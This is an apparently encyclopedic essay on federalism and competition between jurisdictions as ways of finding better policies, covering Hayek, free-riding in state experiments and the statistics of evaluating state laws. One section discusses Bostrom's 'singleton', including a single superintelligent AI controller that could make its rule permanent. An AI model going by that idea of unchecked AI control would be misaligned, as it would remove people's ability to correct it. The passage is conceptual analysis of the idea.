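# Federalism and competition between jurisdictions as ways of discovering better institutions

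## Jurisdictions, competition and institutional discovery

Jurisdictional competition occurs when governments change their policies because they are losing, or fear losing, people, capital, votes, standing or territory to other governments. A jurisdiction is a territory, such as a town, a state in a federation or a country, whose government can set at least some of its own rules. These governments tax, school, police and insure their residents in different ways, and each can see what happens in neighbouring jurisdictions. Many writers have thought that this helps societies find better institutions, meaning the settled rules by which people deal with one another, such as property law, courts and pension systems. David Hume made a version of the case in 1742, using the cities of ancient Greece as his example, and Wohlgemuth (2007), in *Learning through Institutional Competition*, built a modern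 theory on it.

This rivalry does harm when governments undercut one another's taxes and safety rules or go to war, as they have for much of history. Some people would rather have one authority for the whole world, and a few have imagined that authority as an artificial intelligence. To compare the two arrangements, one has to ask how well each allows people to identify bad policies and remove them.

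### Federations and rival states

When competing governments share a common government but keep powers of their own, the arrangement is usually federal. *Federalism as an institutional doctrine* (Da Silva, 2023) defines federalism, in its most basic form, as a way of allocating the final say over subjects such as crime, health care and immigration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003) uses a fuller definition from the political scientist Ronald Watts, "the combination of shared rule and self-rule". In a federation proper, such as Canada or the United States, a constitution divides power between the member units and the common government, neither side can change this division alone, and both govern citizens directly.

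A unitary state may also let its provinces run their own schools or hospitals, but the national legislature can usually take those powers back at any time. In a confederation, the members hold more power. They can typically leave, and they can veto many common decisions, which bind the member governments but do not apply directly to citizens. The American states formed a confederation until 1787, and the Swiss cantons did until 1847. The European Union is closer to a confederation but has several features of a federation.

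Sovereign states compete under different conditions from members of a federation because they have no common government above them. A resident of Ohio who dislikes the state's schools can move to Oregon without permission, whereas a resident of one country needs another country's permission to settle there and, under some governments, permission to leave. Member states of a working federation also do not invade one another, because the common government would stop them. The European treaties of 1958 gave sovereign countries some of what a federation provides, as Wohlgemuth notes, by prohibiting barriers to trade between members and committing them to remove obstacles to the movement of people, services and capital.

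Neither federations nor separate sovereign states are plainly better for learning which institutions work. Policies are easier to compare within a federation because its members share a currency, a body of national law and often a language. But the federal government can impose one rule on all of them and end the comparison. Sovereign states differ in deeper ways, including their whole economic systems, so it is harder to tell which difference produced which result.

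### Hayek: competition as a way of finding out

The most influential argument that competition discovers things was about firms. The Austrian-British economist Friedrich Hayek made it in a 1968 lecture, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002). He began by complaining that economists' models of competition assumed everyone already knew which goods were scarce, what they cost to make and who wanted them. If that were true, he argued, competition would be as pointless as a poetry contest whose winner was known in advance, and a very wasteful way to reach an answer that anyone could have worked out beforehand.

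So the justification for competition has to be ignorance. Hayek had argued in 1945 that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among its members, where no planner can collect it. Competition therefore matters only where its results are unpredictable, and it does good partly by disappointing people, since somebody's plan has to turn out wrong. It shows which methods are better and forces people whose income depends on the market to copy them or lose out. Hayek called this a kind of impersonal coercion and thought it a major reason why people dislike competing. He worried about majorities with the power to stop a few people from trying something new, because the others would then never feel any need to follow.

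Hayek admitted that competition has considerable costs as a discovery procedure, but argued that we should judge it "from the bottom up", against other methods that people could really use, and never against an ideal that nobody knows how to reach. This standard is fair, and it means that comparisons between rival governments and a single ruler should consider both as they would actually be.

Hayek also admitted that if we do not know the facts that competition is supposed to uncover, we cannot tell how many of them it missed. We can check only whether societies that rely on competition do better than societies that do not, and he thought the history of civilization "emphatically" showed that they do. This is a weak test, since those societies differed in many other ways. Government policy can sometimes be tested better. A randomized trial may establish which of two policies works better,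 and we can then check whether competing governments had been moving towards it.

In the lecture, Hayek also distinguishes markets, which find particular and temporary facts (such as what is scarce this month in this town), from science, which looks for general and lasting ones. Policy involves both kinds of facts. Seat belts protect drivers about as well in Ohio as in Oregon, so each state can use the other's findings, but knowing the right price for parking in Cleveland is of little use in Portland.

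### What competition can miss, and what it selects for

The economist Ulrich Witt objected in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2011) that Hayek considered only one of the two kinds of knowledge that competition produces. Hayek wrote about situational knowledge, which is knowledge of which plans can succeed given today's prices and scarcities. He expressly set aside technical progress, and with it knowledge of new products and techniques. New techniques bring harms that nobody can foresee, because the techniques are new. Witt's main example is chlorofluorocarbon gas, which was sold as a cheap refrigerant, fire extinguisher and propellant for hair spray. People learned that it was destroying the ozone layer only years after its use had spread. A government cannot tax or prohibit a harm it cannot predict. Witt therefore called competition an ambiguous discovery procedure, since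 the process that finds improvements also spreads damage.

A pension promise or a loosened banking rule can make a government look successful for ten or twenty years, and its neighbours may all have copied the policy by the time the costs appear.

Another difficulty is that competition may reward bad institutions. Vanberg and Kerber (1994), in *Institutional Competition Among Jurisdictions*, argued in evolutionary terms that survival shows only that something succeeded under the prevailing conditions, so one cannot infer that it is good without knowing what those conditions were. Markets serve customers, so far as they do, because laws against arson, fraud and theft leave better service as the main way to profit. Governments can likewise compete by offering good courts and schools, or by tariffs, confiscation, closed borders and war. Where states gain from conquest, those that last will be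 the ones that are good at war, regardless of the quality of their courts. Vanberg and Kerber proposed judging competition by whether it makes governments respond to the interests of their own citizens. They thought it would do so only under suitable rules, above all rules that secure people's freedom to move. They also wanted something like antitrust law to keep governments from agreeing not to compete.

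### From firms to governments

With those rules in place, Vanberg and Kerber thought Hayek's argument applied to governments "with full force". Legislators cannot know in advance which arrangement will solve a problem, or what their citizens will regard as a problem in the future, so they act on guesses. Workers and investment move from jurisdictions that guess badly to those that guess well, which puts pressure on the losing jurisdictions to copy the successful ones or think of something better. In Charles Tiebout's 1956 model, by contrast, residents sort themselves among towns whose policies are already fixed.

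Governments resemble competing firms only loosely, though, and Vanberg and Kerber themselves describe much of the problem. A dissatisfied shopper can go to another shop, but a dissatisfied resident has to move house and give up local contacts, skills that suit the place and perhaps money sunk in a business. Governments also hold a monopoly over their territory, which shops do not. Vanberg and Kerber answered that a few people about to leave may be enough to discipline a government, just as a few fickle customers discipline a shop, and that capital moves more easily than people do. That is true, but the pressure then comes from those who can leave easily, who may not be the people the government serves worst.

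No one owns a government. A firm's owner keeps the gains from a good decision, but the gains from an honest court system are spread over millions of residents, and the minister who built it sees little of them. Landowners are a partial exception, since property prices respond quickly when people and money arrive or leave. Governments that fail also rarely disappear. Detroit filed for bankruptcy in 2013 and still exists within the same boundaries. New firms can enter a market, but there is no unclaimed land on which to found a new country, so a new jurisdiction has to break away from an old one. A government that makes a mistake therefore usually has to correct it itself. Vanberg and Kerber accordingly expected institutions to improve mainly through changes made by existing governments.

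Politicians want to win the next election, and people who have left do not vote in it. In Wohlgemuth's account, departures matter to a politician only through their effect on those who stay, who may face lower wages, fewer jobs and underfunded public services. It is also hard for a government to tell why someone left, because a person who moves away rejects a whole bundle of taxes, schools and laws. Elections are imprecise too, since voters choose between bundles of promises every four or five years. Still, Wohlgemuth thought that leaving and voting worked best together, with citizens loyal enough to stay and complain but able to leave if nobody listens.

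These are theoretical arguments by economists who favour competition, and they include little measurement. Vanberg and Kerber cite the deregulation and privatization of the 1980s as a case of governments copying what had worked elsewhere. They may be right, but governments also copy one another because a policy is fashionable or because lenders insist on it, and the spread of a policy looks much the same whatever the reason.

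### What error-correction requires

Wohlgemuth treats every institution as a fallible hypothesis about how to solve some collective problem. If that is right, a political order's ability to replace bad institutions matters more than whether it starts with good ones. Correcting errors means noticing that a policy is failing, tracing the failure to the policy, and replacing it. A government may manage only some of these steps. It may know that its schools are getting worse but blame the wrong cause, or know the cause but lack the votes to act.

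Variety alone does not correct errors. If two towns keep different shop hours because their residents prefer different hours, both may be content, but neither has corrected a mistake. There may be good reasons to value variety for its own sake, but they are irrelevant to whether an arrangement corrects its mistakes.

For a set of governments to correct errors by watching one another, five things have to hold:

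- Policies must *vary*. All fifty American states now set the minimum age for buying alcohol at 21, so no comparison among them can show what a lower age would do today.
- Results must be *readable*. A town that cuts bus fares in the month when a large factory opens cannot tell from passenger numbers whether the cheaper fares worked.
- Results must *travel*. If a city quietly drops a job-training scheme that failed, the next city may well pay for the same scheme.
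- Somebody must *replace* what failed. Wohlgemuth's example is the European Union's Common Agricultural Policy, which he thought widely recognized as damaging and yet very hard to revise, because it rested on a web of bargains between governments.
- Errors must *not be shared*. Ten countries that plan their pensions on the same mistaken forecast of life expectancy will run short together, and comparing them will reveal nothing wrong.

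Wohlgemuth cites communism as a warning against committing a large political union to one grand theory, whereas a small local experiment can fail without disaster. Yet separate governments did not by themselves keep the error local, since more than a dozen sovereign states adopted communism, some under Soviet pressure and some through their own revolutions.

None of the five conditions requires competition between governments. A single government could in principle meet all five by trying different policies in different provinces and acting on the results. Competition may help by giving governments a reason to try new policies or drop failed ones, but it may also make the conditions harder to meet.

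### The hypothesis of one controller

The extreme case of a single government is one for the whole world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls the more general idea a singleton, which he defines as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level" that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be a singleton, and so could a superintelligent machine, meaning one far more capable than any human, if nothing else were strong enough to thwart it.

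One AI controller is a narrower idea. It means a single AI system, or one group ruling through AI, that has no rival and can decide or veto the basic policy of every territory. Territories could still differ under it. Bostrom describes a machine that would be almost invisible in daily life and would only enforce a few background conditions, such as security, while people pursued their own ends.

People who want a singleton mostly want to end problems that separate powers cannot solve because each fears what the others will do. Bostrom's examples include arms races, a wasteful race to colonize space, and the danger that one state gains a decisive technological lead and uses it against everybody else. The objection is that a bad singleton would harm everyone at once, without the outside pressures that can correct a single state. If one state among many adopts a ruinous economic system, other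 states may overtake or invade it, some of its people may emigrate, foreign inventions may reach it, and the example of better-run neighbours may inspire reform or revolution. None of this could happen under a bad singleton. Bostrom added that a good singleton might deliberately maintain different societies within itself to reduce the danger, and that surveillance and similar technologies might make any singleton, good or bad, permanent.

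Hayek defended competition on the ground that nobody knows the answers beforehand, and he granted that a mind with full information could simply choose among all the possible outcomes. How much a controller would lose by having no rivals therefore depends partly on how much it already knew and partly on whether it could find out the rest by its own experiments. No singleton exists, with or without AI. Bostrom called it an open question whether one ever will, though he thought life originating on Earth would more likely than not form one eventually.

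## States as laboratories: parallel trials and free-riding

The best-known argument that federations are good at trying out policies comes from a lawsuit about ice. In 1925 the Oklahoma legislature declared the making and selling of ice a public business. New companies needed a licence from a state commission, which could refuse one wherever existing companies already met the public's needs. When a man named Liebmann entered the business in Oklahoma City without a licence, the New State Ice Company, which had one, sued to stop him. The company lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). Justice George Sutherland wrote for the Court that selling ice was a private trade like the grocer's or the baker's, so the law violated the Fourteenth Amendment's protection of liberty, even if Oklahoma called it an experiment.

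In his dissent, Justice Louis Brandeis called the Depression an emergency "more serious than war". Some businessmen blamed it on unrestrained competition and wanted governments to keep new firms out of industries that could already produce more than they sold, much as Oklahoma had done with ice. Brandeis thought the objections to this remedy were grave and warned that it might turn out worse than the disease. But nobody knew whether it would work, and since the sciences had advanced by trial and error, he thought governments should be free to experiment too. He considered it a happy feature of the federal system that one brave state could, if its people wanted, "serve as a laboratory" and test new policies "without risk to the rest of the country".

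Brandeis was arguing against judges who struck down economic laws, and he wanted both the nation and the states to be able to experiment. Lawyers and economists have since used his sentence to support a broader claim he did not make, that many governments will try more new policies than one would. That claim has proved hard to establish.

The ice law was not much of an experiment either, because neither side in the case compared the results with those in a state where anyone could sell ice. By 1932 the law was about seven years old, and the company's lawyers told the Court that the trade had improved, mostly because of the law. The secretary of the ice makers' association testified that service and machinery had improved. Liebmann's lawyers answered that the companies could have done all this without the law. The Court never overruled its decision, but later rulings that gave legislatures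 broad authority over business have in effect superseded it, according to *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann*, a reference article on the case.

### What ten trials are worth

Suppose that any new policy for some problem, such as getting homeless people into housing, has a 20% chance of being good. If ten states each try a different policy, the chance that all ten fail is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the country has about an 89% chance of finding at least one good policy. A government trying the same ten policies one after another would have the same chance of success, but if each policy needed four years to show results, the search could take forty years. When states run the trials side by side, each failed policy also affects only one state's residents.

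Each additional trial adds less than the one before. The second adds 16 percentage points to the chance of success, while the tenth adds fewer than three. The calculation also assumes that the trials succeed or fail independently. If all ten states build on the same mistaken idea, they are in effect running one trial. Other states must be able to use the results, too. Callander and Harstad (2013), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, object that Brandeis overlooked this, because a trial that poses no risk to the rest of the country may also bring it no benefit. They ask why the states need to belong to a federation, since information about policies crosses national borders as well.

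If each of the ten states has a 20% chance of success, on average eight will fail, and each of those would rather have let the others go first.

### Why states wait

Susan Rose-Ackerman gave free-riding in policy experiments its first formal treatment in 1980. The politicians in her model want to be re-elected. A governor may lose office if a new policy fails, but can free-ride by waiting and copying whatever works elsewhere. Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, credit her with showing that local governments may also waste effort by duplicating one another's trials if they do not coordinate.

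In Callander and Harstad's model, two identical states can each try a new policy at a cost *k*. The policy succeeds with probability *p*, and a success is worth 1 to any state that uses it, including one that copies it. If *p* is 0.5 and *k* is 0.3, a state with no neighbour would try the policy, because it expects to gain 0.5 for a cost of 0.3.

Now suppose the neighbour is already running a trial. The state can copy a successful trial at no cost, so running its own helps only if the neighbour's fails and its own succeeds. That happens with probability *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.25. Since 0.25 is less than the trial's cost of 0.3, the state waits. But if the second trial were the only one to succeed, both states would benefit. Its expected benefit to the pair is therefore 2*p*(1 − *p*), or 0.5, which leaves a net gain of 0.2 after the cost.

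| Who runs a trial | Expected gain of a state that tries | Expected gain of a state that waits | Both states together | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| One | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 50% |
| Both | 0.45 | – | 0.9 | 75% |

A state does best if it waits while its neighbour runs a trial, and worst if both wait. Callander and Harstad conclude that exactly one of two such states will run a trial, although the states would do better if both did.

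The same reasoning applies to the ten states above. Assume they are identical, that a good policy is worth 1 to each of them, and that a trial costs 0.15. One state will run a trial, since its expected gain is 0.2. A second will too, because its trial raises its own chance of having a good policy by 0.16. A third trial would add only 0.128 to that state's chance, so the remaining states wait. Yet the ten states together would gain from running all ten trials. Even the tenth would raise each state's chance of a good policy by 2.7 percentage points, a total gain of 0.27 across the country. With only two trials, the chance of finding a good policy is 36% instead of 89%. Cai and Treisman reach a similar result in a model where each local government decides at random whether to run a trial. As the number of local governments grows, the expected number of trials levels off.

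Callander and Harstad suggest that states that copy a policy could pay the state that discovered it. In the two-state example, a payment of 0.1, a tenth of the value of a success, is just enough to persuade both states to try. States do not charge each other for copying a statute, but a federal grant towards the cost of the trial would have much the same effect.

### When states differ

So far the two states have wanted exactly the same thing, so neither loses anything by copying the other. Suppose one state wants a health reform that redistributes more and its neighbour wants one that relies more on markets. Each can still adopt the other's reform, but that reform will fit its own goals badly.

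Suppose the bad fit of a neighbour's version lowers a state's gain by 0.2. A state that runs its own trial still gains 0.25 from the chance that it succeeds while its neighbour fails. It now also gains 0.2 when both succeed, because it can keep the version its residents prefer. This has a 25% chance, so it adds 0.05. The total of 0.3 just covers the cost of a trial, so both states go ahead. Together they expect to gain 0.8, compared with 0.7 for the identical states, only one of which would run a trial.

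Callander and Harstad find that states left to themselves may do better if they differ somewhat. If they differ too much, the benefit disappears because a neighbour's success is no longer worth copying. They also find that the common view that federations work best when their members are alike is true if the states cooperate.

In the model, when two states are fairly similar but not identical, each wants the other to run a trial too, and can encourage this by making its own policy less attractive to copy. The redistributive state therefore chooses a reform even more redistributive than its residents want, and the market-minded state moves too far the other way. Both would be better off if they agreed to try the reforms they prefer, but neither can trust the other to keep the agreement. If they cooperated fully, they would move their reforms closer together, so that a success in one state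 would be more useful in the other.

Callander and Harstad deduce this from an argument that requires politicians to think several moves ahead about their neighbours. It is hard to imagine a governor deliberately making a health plan worse to push the next state into writing its own. It is easier to accept the weaker point that a state choosing a policy for itself has no reason to pick the one other states would learn most from.

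### The policy tournament

Callander and Harstad then add a central government that cannot order the states to run trials or tell them which policies to try. Once the results are in, it chooses one of the two policies and imposes it on both states. Considered on its own, imposing one policy does only harm, since a state may have to give up a policy that works and that its residents like.

But states that expect a common policy to be imposed later may behave differently beforehand. A state that never experiments, or experiments and fails, may be forced to adopt its neighbour's policy, even if that has failed too. A state that succeeds while its neighbour fails will keep its own policy. Callander and Harstad call this a policy tournament, in which the only prize is keeping one's own policy. They argue that federations may therefore gain from letting states experiment and later harmonizing their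 policies, that is, replacing them with a common one.

This works only if trials are unlikely to succeed. When both states succeed, the central government discards one good policy, so a success is worth less than it would be if the states were left alone. In the two-state model, harmonization can therefore do better only when the chance of success is below one half, which rules it out in the example above, where the chance is exactly one half. With a one-in-three chance and a cost of 0.25, it does better if the states are fairly similar. With more states, it can do better only when each trial's chance of success is less than one divided by the number of states, which is less than 2% in a union of fifty.

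The model also assumes that states cannot leave the union. It largely leaves out what happens after harmonization, when no state is trying anything different and there is no alternative against which to judge a common policy that goes wrong. Callander and Harstad accept that a policy area tends to stagnate once the central government has taken it over, but they conjecture that the government will hand it back to the states when conditions change and it needs new ideas. Their example is American welfare policy in the 1990s, when, as the political scientist Jenna Bednar put it, there was a sense that Washington "had run out of ideas". One example does not establish that governments do this reliably, and a government that has gained a power often prefers to keep it.

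### Would a national government try more?

States experiment less than would be best for them collectively. Economists disagree about whether a national government would do better, largely because they make different assumptions about what it can do.

Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, assumed that a national government must have the same policy everywhere. In his model, two regions choose between a familiar policy and an untested one, and the result in one region gives some indication of what would happen in the other. The national government considers what both regions would learn, while a free-riding local government does not, but the national government must try the new policy in both or in neither. Strumpf found that the national government experiments more than local governments do when the regions are very alike or when there are many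 of them, since both conditions make free-riding worse. The result may reverse if there are several untested policies, because local governments can try different ones while the national government tries one at a time.

Strumpf measures experimentation by counting the regions that use a new policy. If a country has two regions and tries one national policy in both, that counts as two experiments, although the country has tested only one idea and has no other region to compare it with.

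He defended the assumption of uniformity by arguing that voters would object to getting the worst experiments and that national policies in industrialized countries are almost always uniform. Cai and Treisman think this is plainly wrong. Even Stalin's government provided schooling in different languages in different republics, and a 2003 survey found that the British government had run well over a hundred pilot schemes in selected areas over five years. They therefore let the national government in their model choose a separate policy for each district, and asked what it would take to win an election.

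In their model, a country has three districts and lasts for two periods. Two candidates for national office each promise a policy for every district, and the winner needs a majority in only two. Suppose a new policy has a 40% chance of success, a success is worth 1 per period, and a failure is worth −2, after which the district returns to its old policy. The district that tries it expects to lose 0.8 in the first period and gain 0.4 in the second, so no district will volunteer. But if the other two can copy a success and get 80% of its value, each expects to gain 0.32, and the trial is worth 0.24 to the country as a whole. A national government would therefore have reason to run a trial that separate governments would not.

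Now suppose that a district that copies the policy gets only 40% of its original value. The other two districts expect to gain 0.16 each, which is less in total than the 0.4 lost by the district that runs the trial, so the country would be better off without the trial. But two districts out of three still gain, so a candidate who promises to run the trial in the remaining district will beat one who promises no trials at all. Cai and Treisman conclude that centralized democracies usually experiment too much and decentralized ones too little.

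Cai and Treisman's argument depends heavily on the assumption that the winning districts never compensate the district that bears the risk. If the winners had to pay that district enough for it to agree, the harmful trial would no longer attract a majority, and the useful one would still go ahead. Cai and Treisman also treat each government as a single decision-maker, but in a real legislature, members from the unlucky district could bargain for something in return or block the plan.

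Kollman, Miller and Page reached a more favourable verdict on decentralization in 2000, using computer simulations of organizations searching for solutions to problems. They found that many searchers working in parallel did better than one central searcher on problems of moderate complexity. Their result assumes that the centre searches as one sophisticated unit, while local units can follow different strategies. Cai and Treisman object that any central government could tell its own agents to search in parallel, so the simulations compare ways of searching and are of little help in comparing federal and unitary states. The objection is fair in principle, but finding out whether central governments actually do this, and whether they act on what they find, requires looking at their record rather than at simulations.

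The models also differ on whether local governments would try different policies. Strumpf thought they might, because a government learns more from a new experiment than from repeating its neighbour's. Cai and Treisman thought they would often all choose whichever experiment looked most promising. Both may be right, since it makes sense to spread out when several policies look about equally good, but every government will want to start with a policy that looks much better than the rest. In Cai and Treisman's example, a central government studying road deaths could spread its trial speed limits evenly across the plausible range, whereas separate governments might choose limits too close together for anyone to tell what difference the limit made.

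### Who does the experimenting

In recent years American states have passed new kinds of laws on climate change, voter identification, gun ownership and much else, more than free-riding models predict. A common explanation is that governors innovate to build a reputation and win higher office. Strumpf found that whether this held depended on how he modelled elections, and that ambition could also make politicians more cautious.

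Tyler and Gerken (2021) offer another explanation in *The Myth of the Laboratories of Democracy*. State governments are short of money, expertise and reasons to take risks, but national networks of activists, interest groups and donors make up for this by doing "the lion's share" of the work needed to enact new policies. In Iowa, for example, Republicans won full control of the government in the 2016 elections, for the first time in nearly two decades, and soon changed the law on public-sector unions. The bill drew heavily on a proposal by the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative-leaning national organization. A network of right-leaning think tanks published briefs supporting it, and the Iowa chapter of Americans for Prosperity, a group founded by Charles and David Koch, pressed legislators to commit themselves publicly.

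If Tyler and Gerken are right, free-riding may be less of an obstacle than the models imply. A governor gains little when other states copy a successful policy, but a national organization that wants the same law in thirty states gains each time one adopts it, so it has a reason to pay for the first trial.

Tyler and Gerken think courts should stop trying to protect state autonomy and instead set fair rules for competition between these networks. Gerken had already debated state autonomy with the law professor Ilya Somin in early 2017. Somin argued that anyone who values state power should want judges to enforce limits on federal power, and Gerken responded in *Sovereignty is the Wrong Path for Federalism* (2017). Somin replied in *Why we need enforceable constitutional limits on federal power*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, that without such limits Washington could override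 the states that disagreed with it.

His point also applies to the later article, since an organization can try out a law in Iowa only if Iowa has the power to pass it. But courts do not always protect experiments, and in 1932 the Supreme Court ended Oklahoma's.

If outside organizations do most of the work, a further difficulty is that they want states to adopt their policies, and they go where they have political influence, whether or not the state is a good place to test the policies. An organization that has spent years promoting a law also has little reason to publicize the law's failure. Tyler and Gerken count any policy new to a state as an innovation, whether or not it improves on the old one, so their evidence concerns who gets new laws passed. A state may pass many new laws and still learn little if nobody measures their effects.

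## When a policy's result can be read

The effect of a new law may be hard to isolate even when somebody measures what happened afterward. If a state lowers its speed limit and road deaths fall, other governments still need to know how many people would have died under the old limit, which nobody can observe.

### Comparing the changes

Researchers who study state laws usually estimate what would have happened without a law by using a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the place that has the law with similar places that don't. For example, of two imaginary neighbouring states, Avon lowers its speed limit and Brook does not.

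| | Road deaths per 100,000 people, before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avon (new limit) | 12 | 9 | −3 |
| Brook (old limit) | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −2 |

Road deaths per 100,000 people fell by 3 in Avon, which passed the law, and by 1 in Brook, which did not. Difference-in-differences subtracts Brook's change from Avon's, which gives an estimate of 2 deaths per 100,000 prevented by the law. Avon's change alone would overstate the effect, because something besides the law was also making roads safer. Comparing only the two states' current rates, which are both 9, would miss the effect, because Avon's roads were more dangerous to begin with. Real studies use much the same method with dozens of states that adopt a law in different years.

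The estimate is right only if Avon's deaths would have fallen by 1 without the law, as Brook's did. Researchers often check whether the states' trends were parallel before the law. Griffin, Schuler and colleagues (2021) warn in *Moving beyond the classic difference-in-differences model* that this check cannot test the assumption, which is about what would have happened after the law, and that it can produce misleading results.

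### What spoils the comparison

States choose their own laws, often because something has gone wrong. Suppose Avon normally had 10.5 deaths per 100,000 people, and its legislature acted after an unusually bad year of 12. Without any law, Avon would probably have returned to its usual rate and then shared Brook's fall of 1, ending at 9.5. The new limit would have prevented only 0.5 deaths per 100,000, a quarter of the estimate.

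Legislators also tend to change several laws together. Many American states responded to the opioid crisis by making naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses, easier to get and, at about the same time, shielding people from prosecution if they called for help. Griffin, Schuler and colleagues (2021), in *Methodological considerations for estimating policy effects in the context of co-occurring policies*, added the effects of two invented laws to real figures for opioid deaths. When states passed both laws within about a year, an analysis that ignored the second overstated the effect of the first by 82% under one statistical model and 90% under the more usual one. Including both laws removed nearly all of this bias but made the estimates less precise. Yet of 145 studies of opioid policies published between 2005 and 2018, 94 did not account for any other law.

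Laws with the same name may also differ. Some states require doctors to check a patient's record in a prescription database before prescribing opioids, while others only require them to register with the database. Rubinstein, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in *State policy heterogeneity analyses*, point out that researchers often count both as the same policy. The policy may then appear to work better in some kinds of states than in others only because those states passed a stricter version.

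Finally, people and businesses move. If a tax cut draws 1,000 jobs from Brook to Avon, difference-in-differences adds Avon's gain to Brook's loss and gives an effect of 2,000 jobs, although the two states together have gained none. Rubinstein and colleagues, like most researchers in the field, assume that one state's policy does not affect another's results. That assumption is awkward for defenders of jurisdictional competition, because the movement that is supposed to put pressure on governments also makes their policies harder to compare.

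### How often researchers find a real effect

Even a study that avoids all these problems may miss a policy's effect, because there are only fifty states and their results vary a great deal from year to year for reasons nobody can identify. Statisticians call a study's chance of detecting a real effect its power, and they usually aim for 80%.

In *Evaluating Methods to Estimate the Effect of State Laws on Firearm Deaths* (2018), Schell, Griffin and Morral, researchers at the RAND Corporation, tested how often the statistical models commonly used to study American gun laws could find an effect of known size. They took the real firearm death rates of the fifty states from 1979 to 2014, picked 3, 15 or 35 states at random, and gave each an imaginary law starting on a random date. In some simulations the law did nothing. In others they adjusted the death figures as though it had raised or lowered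 gun deaths by about 3%, or 1,000 deaths a year if every state had the law. The effect arrived either at once or over five years. They ran each version 5,000 times.

| States with the law | Average of all models | Best model, immediate effect | Best model, effect growing over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 8% | 5% |
| 15 | 12% | 27% | 12% |
| 35 | 21% | 50% | 22% |

Chance alone would produce a significant result in the right direction 2.5% of the time. When only three states had a law whose effect grew slowly, 18% of the best model's significant results pointed in the wrong direction, so that a law that reduced deaths appeared to increase them, or the reverse. Significant results also exaggerated the size of the effect, because only unusually large estimates reached significance. Many of the models also found effects that did not exist too often. Schell and colleagues estimate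 that gun studies make this mistake about one time in six, instead of the one in twenty that researchers claim.

The simulations were also easier than real research, since real states do not adopt laws at random and nobody knows how quickly a law will take effect. Researchers also cannot collect more data, because the figures already include virtually every gun death in the country. If 25 states adopted a law that caused 5,000 additional deaths over ten years, Schell and colleagues would not expect researchers to find a statistically significant effect. A legislature that repealed only laws with statistically significant harms would keep most of its harmful laws.

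This may help explain why researchers disagree about laws that make it easier to carry a concealed gun. *Justify your model*, a set of slides by Schell, Morral and colleagues, lists seven published estimates of how these laws affect murder, ranging from a 5% fall to a 7% rise. The estimates use similar or identical data, so they differ largely because of the researchers' statistical choices.

The effects of opioid laws are no easier to detect. In the first of their 2021 papers, Griffin and colleagues ran similar simulations with opioid deaths from 1999 to 2016. Even when 30 states adopted a law that changed deaths by 25%, the standard difference-in-differences model detected the effect only 27% of the time if it gave larger states more weight, and 40% if it did not. A model that also used the previous year's death rate detected it 73% of the time with the weighting and 81% without it. But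 for a law that changed deaths by 5%, or about 700 a year nationally, none of the main models detected the effect more than 11% of the time.

Rubinstein and colleagues calculate that if 25 randomly chosen states adopted a law and 25 did not, the law's effect would have to be larger than 0.8 standard deviations for a simple comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it (80% power). The standard deviation measures how much states ordinarily differ. If road death rates had a standard deviation of 4 per 100,000, a new speed limit would have to prevent more than 3 deaths per 100,000. Comparing only the most similar states reduces bias but leaves less data. In one example in *Emulating Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials to Evaluate Health Policies and Interventions* (2026), a study of lotteries announced by Midwestern states would have 61% power with four well-matched comparison states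 and 38% if it included only states that held lotteries.

A policy's effect also becomes harder to judge when almost every state has adopted it. *Which Policy Works, and Where?* (2026) reports simulations of 40 states in which one common test wrongly found an effect 17% of the time when a single state adopted the policy in each wave. The rate fell to about 6% with ten states in each wave, but rose above 13% when only two states were left without the policy. When governments quickly copy a policy that seems successful, they therefore remove the comparison needed to check whether it works.

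State trials can still teach us something. The gun simulations concern small effects on an outcome with many causes, whereas the effect of a cigarette tax that halved sales within a month would be obvious. Schell and colleagues recommend that researchers estimate how likely each possible effect of a law is, instead of sorting laws into those with and without significant effects. A later RAND study that took this approach, reported by Ideastream Public Media (2020), estimated a 97% chance that laws requiring gun owners to keep guns away from children were associated with fewer gun deaths. Schell said researchers could study such laws because so many states had tried them. When only a couple of states have a law, he said, "you're just never going to reliably detect" its effect. Even after decades of differing state laws, Schell, Smart and colleagues (2024), in *State Policies Regulating Firearms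 and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, still described the effects of many gun policies as uncertain.

Governments also want to know whether a policy would work for them, which its average effect cannot settle. Rubinstein and colleagues note that a law that helps on average may do harm in a particular state. They propose estimating a range of plausible effects for each state, which is less satisfying than a single number but closer to what a legislator needs.

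### From scattered choices to designed trials

Differing state laws make poor experiments, but researchers could design better ones. *Federal Laboratories of Democracy*, by the law professors Wiseman and Owen (2018), places policy experiments on a continuum. At one end, states adopt whatever laws they like, and any lessons are accidental. At the other, researchers state a hypothesis, assign the policy at random, collect the same data everywhere, publish the analysis and repeat the trial with adjustments. In between are "tin-standard experiments", which have vaguer hypotheses and patchier data. Wiseman and Owen think these are sometimes the best anyone can hope for.

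Wiseman and Owen then sort experiments by how rigorous they are and how much the federal government takes part. Judges who praise the states as laboratories seem to imagine moderately or very rigorous experiments with little federal involvement. Wiseman and Owen think most real policymaking involves both state and federal governments and has hardly any experimental rigour.

They give several reasons why states left to themselves produce results that are hard to interpret. American states differ from one another far more than the laboratory rats in a medical experiment do, which makes it harder to tell what a policy caused. A state may also change its policy because a neighbour's seems to be working, before anyone has enough data to tell. Officials who have just persuaded the public that a programme will work have little reason to pay for a study that might prove them wrong, and still less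 to collect data mainly for the benefit of other states. States that do collect data may define and record things differently. Random assignment is the best remedy for most of these problems, but somebody must have the power to assign policies to states, and federalism exists partly to deny the central government that power.

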